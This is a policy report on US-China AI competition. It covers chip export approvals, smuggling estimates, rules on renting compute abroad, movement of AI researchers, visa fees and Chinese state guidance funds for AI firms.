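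Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the approvals covered at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026.

In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Nvidia's sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. In November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, although American rules still allow H200 sales.

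### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy complete servers through a company in a third country, which sends them on to China through brokers. Chinese law doesn't forbid the resale of chips that America restricts, so the brokers can advertise fairly openly.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China this way through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country at that time. Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates:

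- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Indictments and news investigations describe the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increased it to cover undetected smuggling, on the assumption that the public learns of about a quarter of the total. The result was about 530,000.
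- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips). It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The result was about 700,000.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse three people associated with Super Micro, a California server maker, of scheming to divert $2.5 billion in technology to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. No court has ruled on either case, and Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

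The assumed detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI based it partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. At 80%, investigators would already know about most of the smuggling.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is large and involves the goods that smugglers want.

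The true total may be near the top of Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so that would be more than a million H100-equivalents, though the estimate may include deliveries in 2026.

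Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia has software that can verify which country a chip is in, but it has opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make such checks compulsory. It now says it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use the software. By Nvidia's own count, the software monitors just over 100,000 processors, compared with the 5.9 million the company will make this year.

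### Renting chips abroad

Until November, Chinese companies could rent computing power on chips they were not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a company selling computing capacity doesn't export anything to its customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS now argues that its 2023 rules already covered some of this business.

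Rented chips supplied about a third of the compute available to Chinese companies for frontier training. Some data-centre owners relied heavily on Chinese tenants. DayOne, a Singapore company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, probably ByteDance, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

A new rule took effect on 19 November, a week after Huang had resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. (He has since returned.) It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how BIS measures that power:

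chip's score = peak trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 can theoretically perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832. The limit is 12 million, so a data centre reaches it with 758 H100s. The example training run at the start of this reference needed 35,000, so a Chinese company couldn't train a frontier model below the limit. It couldn't split the training between smaller sites either, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The company could still answer users' questions from small, separate clusters. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move towards training at home and serving users from abroad.

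The rule now requires chip sellers to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers chips that data centres have already installed, and their owners have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off Chinese customers. To hinder smuggling, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

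According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. That exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can train language models. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect also depends on how many it grants.

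The rule has already disrupted business in South-East Asia. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to four countries there, and banks withheld about $500 million of credit from a company that planned to supply ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

The effect on Chinese models is less certain. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One source partly blamed stronger defences against distillation and said the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The rule can hardly have caused the delay so far, because it had been in force for only a week and existing suppliers still had almost three months to comply.

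Moonshot is more exposed because it prefers to rent compute abroad. It has released a major model about every six months and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. In that case, its next major model, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Kyle Chan told Lin that losing rented chips would mainly affect the first stage of training for flagship models, while defences against distillation affect the later stages and so slow smaller updates sooner.

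### Chips from foreign factories

A Chinese company can also design an AI chip and have a foreign factory make it, sometimes by hiding who the real customer is. The best-known case involves Huawei, which TSMC has been unable to supply since 2020. TSMC made dies for a Chinese designer called Sophgo. In 2024, researchers found a matching die inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei.

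CSIS estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million dies this way, and SemiAnalysis estimated about 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so if every die worked, Huawei could have built the equivalent of 760,000 to 1.1 million H100s. This one case may have given China more computing power than all smuggling did, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

American rules presume that any advanced logic chip from an unvetted designer is a restricted AI chip. A factory could overcome that presumption with evidence about the chip, but the November rule allows fewer ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* calls this a ban on Chinese designers using TSMC or Samsung. But lawyers describe it as a licence requirement, and Holland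 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that it also affects designers in friendly countries such as Israel.

### Why Beijing refuses some chips

China has restricted imports of American chips even when Washington allowed them. It discouraged purchases of the H20 after sales resumed in 2025. Later that year it reportedly ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, but required each company to keep most of its US allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland.

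In November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its revenue from H200 sales to China was $2.4 billion in the latest quarter and less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the one before, a total of less than $3.5 billion. That would be under $6,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far below what such chips normally cost. Either the reported number is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold.

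Beijing's refusals make sense if it cares more about having its own chip industry than about compute this year. Huawei needs customers who will find and fix the faults in its software, but most developers prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. American supply is also unreliable. Washington stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, and Nvidia ended H200 shipments without explanation. Chinese officials worry that American chips could contain hidden controls, and proposals in Congress to track each chip's location give them more reason to worry.

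Refusing H200s also set China back less while its companies could rent better chips in Malaysia, and it will set China back more now that Washington is closing that route. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, together they have about two-thirds of the computing power of the chips Huawei will produce this year.

### Whether the controls backfire

Huang argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia would profit directly from looser rules, and Huang lobbied the administration for the decision on the H200. But independent analysts such as Chan also think the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

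The figures partly support them. Since the controls began, Chinese suppliers have taken a large share of the Chinese market from Nvidia, and Huawei's output is growing quickly. Chinese companies would probably not have bought as many Huawei chips if they could have freely bought Nvidia's best ones.

Huawei built much of its early output from foreign parts, including dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can make. So far the limits on supply have mattered more, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia through 2028.

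Selling China more American chips probably would not hold Huawei back in the short term, because Huawei is short of memory and seems able to sell everything it makes. For now, extra H200s would mostly add to China's compute. They could harm Huawei more over several years if developers stopped adapting their software to its chips.

The argument about lost revenue was stronger a few years ago. In 2023 Nvidia earned 20–25% of its data-centre revenue from China and other countries that the new controls affected. In the latest quarter, licensed sales to China brought in about 2%, yet Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the November rule could cost the company another $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*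 (2026). That is about a tenth of a year's revenue at the current rate. Nvidia expects no loss because it has more orders than it can fill, but it would lose revenue if demand elsewhere weakened.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies want many more chips than they can get. Several Chinese executives have named the shortage as their main constraint, and the licensing data support them. American companies asked to ship 2.5 million chips that BIS did not approve, which is almost three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Some buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected a cut.

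The controls have done less to hold back Chinese models, which have stayed within months of American ones, partly because so much American computing power still reached their developers. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well strictly enforced controls would work. Moonshot's Kimi K4 will be an early test. The company released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so K4 should appear in January 2027 if that pace holds.

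## Where AI researchers train and work

More researchers who publish at the leading AI conference now work in China than in the United States. But American companies offer better pay and more chips, and most Chinese researchers who settle in America stay there. Studies of AI talent seem to disagree mainly because they count different groups.

### Counting conference authors

Most figures on top researchers come from tracing the careers of people with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference that accepted about a fifth of submissions in 2019. Analysts use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin, the country of graduate school to show where they trained, and their current employer to show where they work. MacroPolo (2019), a research team at the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, applied this method to papers from 2018.

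Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the latest count. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that they traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 using self-reported career histories. The 2019 figures below come from a sample of 675 authors described in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The ranges for 2022 reflect small differences between the Paulson Institute's count and Carnegie China's.

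| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Took first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |

Differences between the samples may explain a few percentage points of this change, but not most of it. The number of authors in America has probably more than doubled even though their share fell, because NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019.

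A set of nearly 6,000 papers also represents a broad elite of researchers. In MacroPolo's count of 2018 papers, Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about a quarter of the work in a wider upper tier. There is some evidence that China has since become stronger near the top. According to Stanford HAI, it produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024.

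Conference counts probably understate American strength in frontier AI. *China is winning the AI talent race* points out that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work at secretive companies. Google was the top workplace for NeurIPS authors in 2022, but Peking and Tsinghua universities now hold the first two places, perhaps partly because Google publishes less. The counts also miss engineers who keep huge training runs going but rarely write papers.

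Patents are a worse guide. According to Stanford HAI, China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%. But among AI patents granted since 2010, American ones received 52% of the citations from later patents and Chinese ones 30%. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country.

Stanford HAI also uses profiles compiled by the data company Zeki, which identifies people from papers, patents, software and models. The profiles cover a much larger group, with 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Zeki's data leave out China, so they cannot support Stanford HAI's conclusion that America has more AI talent than any other country.

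### Who stays, who arrives and who never left

Three widely quoted findings seem hard to reconcile.

| Finding | People counted |
|---|---|
| 87 of 100 were still at American institutions in 2025 | Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who were at American institutions in 2019 |
| Moves to the United States have fallen 89% since 2017 | AI authors and inventors in countries other than China |
| 53.5% have only ever had Chinese affiliations | Authors of DeepSeek's main papers whose careers are known |

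Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of the 100 researchers who had already reached America, ten had left for Chinese institutions and three for other countries, a loss of about 2.3% a year. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, but even the lower figure would mean that most stayed. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

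Stanford HAI describes the 89% fall as a drop in the number of people moving to the United States, but its detailed chart shows arrivals minus departures. That net gain peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, as they appear to be, the United States still gained about 310 people in 2025, or one for every 700 already there. Net gains this small can nearly stop without changing the total much for years. Zeki's data also cannot show whether Chinese researchers have stopped coming.

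In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, updated their study of people who work on Chinese models. The update covers 356 people credited on seven DeepSeek papers. Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271 of them, including 145 who had no foreign ones. The share of all 356 with no foreign affiliations could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on the careers of the other 85. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had exclusively Chinese careers, so foreign experience seems more common in DeepSeek's core team than among its other researchers.

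Johnston and Zegart also warn that America trains researchers who then leave, citing the 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience, most of whom are now in China. Their sample can't show how common that is, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers and leaves out anyone who moved from Beijing to Google and stayed. Many of the stays in America were also short. Zegart and Johnston's original study of 223 authors, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year there.

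The three findings are therefore compatible. The United States keeps most of the Chinese researchers it has but gains fewer newcomers from other countries, and China now trains enough people at home to staff a leading laboratory.

The NeurIPS figures show the same change on a larger scale. In 2019, 56% of authors with a Chinese first degree were at American institutions. Qian puts the Chinese-origin share of top researchers in America at 35.7% in 2025. Combined with the shares in the table, that means only about a fifth of Chinese-origin authors worked in America that year. They still made up a large part of the American workforce because there were so many more of them in total. Carnegie China found that their share had risen four points since 2022, but the Paulson Institute had already put it at 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*,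 so the rise may depend on which sample is used.

### American limits on entry

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for several years. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new H-1B petitions, and in September 2026 he extended the requirement for another year. Business Standard's *H-1B shock continues* explains that the payment applies mainly to people outside the United States. Renewals are exempt, as are graduates already in the country on student visas, who are a major source of new H-1B workers.

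Employers don't currently have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, ruling that the president's power to restrict entry doesn't include a power to tax, according to The National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). A judge in California also blocked it in late September. But a court in Washington had sided with the government in December 2025, and the Supreme Court may have to settle the conflict. By late October, the immigration agency had begun approving some petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. The agency says it will collect the fee if higher courts allow it.

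A separate proposal from the Department of Homeland Security could affect AI researchers more. It would charge about $103,000 for every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B limit. The fee would cover almost anyone getting a new visa, including people already in the country, according to Caldwell (2026) in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*.

The US government now also favours better-paid applicants when it selects H-1B petitions, which probably helps AI companies. The largest outsourcing firms cut their registrations from 24,946 to 2,055, and the share of registrants with at least an American master's degree rose from 45.1% to 66.1%, according to White House figures in Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year*. A leading laboratory could easily afford the $100,000 fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a start-up might not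 be able to.

For Chinese researchers, student visas probably matter more than H-1B fees, since many first come to America for a doctorate. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays and uncertainty over these visas from 2018. They also describe espionage cases against Chinese scientists, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government.

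The H-1B fee cannot explain most of the 89% fall in arrivals. Stanford HAI reports that arrivals fell 80% in the latest year alone, which implies that they had already dropped by nearly half before then. The fee began only in late September 2025. The NeurIPS data may not yet reflect recent policy at all, because many of the researchers included chose where to study or work years ago.

### Chinese recruitment and limits on exit

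China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, but few foreigners have come. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, one had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The ratio seems to be based on where researchers come from and where they work, in which case it wouldn't count Chinese researchers who trained in America and went home.

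Chinese companies have had more success with those returnees. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes several. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run its model research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which has since put Yao in charge of all its foundation models. But Pang Tianyu, whom Tencent hired from a laboratory in Singapore in February 2026, reportedly left within nine months.

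Beijing also makes it harder for its own experts to leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* says officials decide who needs approval based on each person's importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. By September, some of these employees' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the limits cover.

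Separate Chinese rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens who threaten "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns that officials can define such offences vaguely and change the definitions easily.

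These limits may keep some experts in China, but they give researchers in California a reason not to return. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that young engineers may leave before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

American laboratories have benefited for decades from Chinese researchers moving to the United States. Chinese exit controls and American entry controls both reduce that movement. American employers and state governments have challenged the H-1B fee in court, while Chinese engineers often can't find out in advance whether China's travel limits apply to them.

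### Pay, staff and chips

Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, according to Qian. Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to hire experts from competitors, and one founder claims that the company made an offer worth $1.25 billion over four years. Very few people receive such offers. Chinese AI and chip firms have begun giving employees shares to keep them from leaving.

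Chinese laboratories can also be much smaller than American ones. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The gap in research staff is probably smaller, because many of Anthropic's employees sell and support its products. DeepSeek is also smaller than the AI divisions of China's technology giants.

The shortage of chips makes Chinese jobs less attractive, because researchers have less freedom to test new ideas. Some ideas can be tested only in very large experiments, and a small company with few chips cannot run many of those, even if it has as much compute per employee as a larger company. DeepSeek may have as much compute per employee as Anthropic, because it has a twentieth of the staff and, if it is typical of leading Chinese companies, about a sixteenth of an American leader's compute.

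China has also become more attractive to AI researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang note that ten years ago, Chinese researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced AI had few options at home. Now these researchers can do so without moving across the world or working in a second language.

### How much talent could change

Talent is unlikely to change who leads by 2028 or 2029. Companies already employ most of the people who will build the next few generations of models, and few of those people change countries in any one year. China's larger number of researchers also helps little while chips are scarce. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress rises with roughly the 0.47 power of the number of researchers when compute stays the same. China has 1.2 times as many NeurIPS authors as the United States, so by that formula its progress would be about 9% faster if the two countries had equal compute,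 but their compute is far from equal. This is only a rough guide, because the project built its model for AI researchers inside one company.

A few individuals could matter more than these averages suggest. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went back to China, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot, which makes China's strongest model. Counting Yang as one departure in 100 badly understates what America lost. Yet even Moonshot remains months behind, and it depends heavily on rented foreign chips.

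Talent could make a real difference over ten years, though departures alone would do limited damage to the United States. If Chinese-origin researchers kept leaving at 2.3% a year, about 21% of those now in the country would leave within a decade, or roughly 7% of its top researchers. The greater danger is that new researchers won't come to replace them. More than half of NeurIPS authors now start their careers in China, and today's doctoral students will be running laboratories by the mid-2030s.

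If China also has enough good chips by then, a large advantage in researchers could help it take the lead. That assumes people will still do most of the research, which looks doubtful over ten years because AI already writes most of the code at leading American companies. As AI takes over more of the work, the contest will depend more on chips.

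## State plans and public money in the United States and China

Private companies pay for most frontier AI in both the United States and China. Both governments have published ambitious plans, but they spend mainly on chipmaking, research and wider use of AI, and relatively little on the companies that train the best models. The Chinese state is involved in more ways than the American one, as an investor, a supplier of cheap computing power and a customer.

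### American plans

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), in July 2025. The plan sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. Under the plan, federal agencies are to remove rules that slow AI companies down, speed up permits for data centres and power plants, and help sell American AI abroad. The plan has no budget of its own, and much of it would cost the government little because private companies would do the building.

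The export policy aims to sell friendly countries complete packages of American AI chips, data centres, models and applications. An executive order in the same month told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose such packages, which federal lenders can help finance. The plan warns that countries unable to get American AI will turn to America's rivals. But Washington's chip rules of November 2026 work against this policy by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and several other likely customers.

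In November 2025 President Trump ordered a second large programme, the Genesis Mission, to use AI in scientific research. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, is to build an AI platform for scientists and choose problems in energy and national security for them to solve. The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025) reported that officials gave no estimate of the cost. Genesis mostly applies AI to other sciences and leaves the race for the best general model to companies, whereas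 in the Manhattan Project the government set out to build the decisive technology itself.

The largest American subsidies go to chipmaking. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories, plus a tax credit for 25% of a company's investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel, mostly unpaid grants, into about a tenth of the company's shares. Some people have since suggested that the government should own part of the AI companies too. *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* describes a trade in which the companies would give the government shares in return for federal land, faster energy permits, access to the power grid and security clearances. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise cash elsewhere, so permits and power may be worth more to them than federal money.

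### Chinese plans

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the country's first national AI strategy, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). *Full Stack* (2025) is a report by RAND, an American think tank that does much of its work for the US government. It says the Chinese government wanted AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. The target for other industries is more than ten times the target for the AI industry itself, so even in 2017 the planners expected most of the benefit to come from using AI rather than selling it.

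In the AI Plus plan of August 2025, the State Council (2025) takes that idea further by telling ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't explain how officials should calculate this rate, and its examples of smart devices include cars, phones, computers and household appliances. If a new phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the targets without much of the industrial change that matters most in Ding's theory.

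AI Plus calls for more fiscal support, "patient capital" that can wait years for a return, and government purchases of AI. Like the American plan, it leaves the amounts for others to decide. It also calls for better ways to assess and manage the risks of state investments, which suggests that officials expect some to fail. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a later plan for manufacturing sets the more concrete task of selecting 1,000 firms as models for others.

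DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that China's current Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, is the first since the United States and its partners restricted the country's access to advanced chips. The first part after the plan's general goals is about industry, and it opens with chapters on upgrading traditional industries and developing new ones (EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). The plan also makes "embodied" AI, meaning robots and drones, a national goal, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a research institute of Finland's central bank.

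Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has only a small place in the plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes a call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", the term's first appearance in a major national policy document apart from a brief mention in 2023. The Chinese phrase can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which doesn't necessarily imply a machine as capable as a person. The wording doesn't commit Beijing to a date or method. It weakens the claim that Chinese leaders have no interest in AGI, but a single phrase is poor evidence that they are secretly racing to build it.

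The two countries' plans have more in common than their slogans suggest. Both promote AI in science, more electricity for data centres, domestic chips and open-weight models, and both set conditions on models' output. They differ most clearly on domestic use of AI, for which Beijing sets numerical targets that local officials must try to meet. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati warns that this all-in approach doesn't guarantee success. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security risks of trade with China, argues that open models and Chinese manufacturing reinforce each other.

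### How Chinese state money reaches firms

China's national government invests directly through a few very large funds. The third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $50 billion. That is more than the factory grants in the American CHIPS Act, though the act also offers a tax credit with no fixed limit. A newer national fund for AI start-ups has $8.2 billion, according to RAND.

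Much more money passes through government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds that buy stakes in firms in favoured industries. A government agency usually manages the fund and can veto its investments. The money comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. Most of the money first goes into other funds, which choose the firms.

Provinces and cities run many of these funds and often want the money to help the local economy. In March 2025, for instance, Zhipu, a Beijing company, raised more than a billion yuan ($137 million) from investors including a fund of Hangzhou's city investment group. Zhipu said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in Hangzhou's province and the surrounding region, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*.

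The city group was also a customer. Zhipu worked with it in 2025 on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a summary of Epoch AI research. That year Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own systems, and its customers included government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. These installations had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of about 49%, compared with 19% for selling access to its models online.

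Yet Zhipu has deliberately cut back on these installations, which fell to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Each customer needed its own delivery and maintenance, so costs grew with sales. State customers helped Zhipu survive its early years, but its rapid growth in 2026 came mostly from selling the same online service to many users.

China's local governments also make computing power cheaper. Some give start-ups vouchers to pay part of their data-centre bills, which helps small firms compete for scarce chips but doesn't increase the supply. The national government is building a network to pool capacity across public and private data centres, and cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up state-backed AI laboratories. RAND expects cheap computing power and support for research to speed up Chinese AI, but it criticises officials for allocating chips inefficiently.

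### What government investors achieved

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of guidance funds in AI. It combined two databases of Chinese investments with company registration records to trace money from 1,863 government funds, through up to four layers of other funds, to firms that made something. It could trace more than 90% of the money this way. Across all industries, the funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023.

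To find AI firms, the economists searched the registered business descriptions of 80 million Chinese firms for terms such as "machine learning", "big data" and "automation". The search found 1.4 million firms, far more than anyone would normally call AI companies. Government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 of them since 2000, an average of about $19 million per firm, which would pay for very little frontier training.

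The economists then compared firms with government investors, firms with private investors and firms with neither, using the number of AI software products each had made:

- **Starting point.** Firms that private funds chose had produced three times as much software by the time of the investment as firms that government funds chose.
- **Growth.** By the end of 2023, firms with government investors had increased their software output by around 500%, a higher rate than firms with private investors. Private investors' firms still produced more in total.
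- **Location.** Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces. Government funds are spread much more like the AI firms themselves and are most overrepresented in poorer provinces.
- **Local knowledge.** Firms whose investors came from the same place later produced more software than firms with investors from elsewhere, although the two groups had looked alike beforehand. This was true of both government and private funds.

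The growth result is less impressive than it looks, because a small firm can easily grow by a large percentage. A firm that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products. A count of products also doesn't measure their quality. The results are still evidence against the view that officials simply waste the money on well-connected firms, since such firms would be unlikely to have grown so fast.

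Among firms in the study that received both government and private money, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. This order alone doesn't show that government investment attracted private investors, because government funds may prefer younger firms. But private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked a firm directly than when government money had reached it through another fund. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software. Private investors seem to have valued the government's choice of a firm more than the money itself, probably because government policy can determine whether a Chinese firm succeeds.

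Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns from guidance funds justify the spending, and that giving officials so much discretion creates a risk of corruption. Their data end in 2023, when most of today's leading Chinese developers were new or didn't yet exist. The study is good evidence about how China built a broad software industry, but much weaker evidence about frontier models.

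### Public and private spending compared

Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion in Chinese ones. The American figure is 23 times as large, but the comparison leaves out much of the funding for Chinese AI.

The private investment figures omit China's government guidance funds. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap* argues that the $184 billion these funds invested considerably narrows the gap with the United States. They narrow it less than that sum suggests, because they invested the money over more than 20 years. If they had invested all of it between 2015 and 2023, the average would be about $20 billion a year. Adding $20 billion to China's private investment for 2025 would cut the American lead from 23 times to about nine. The funds probably invested more than the average in recent years, but much of the money went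 to firms only loosely connected to AI.

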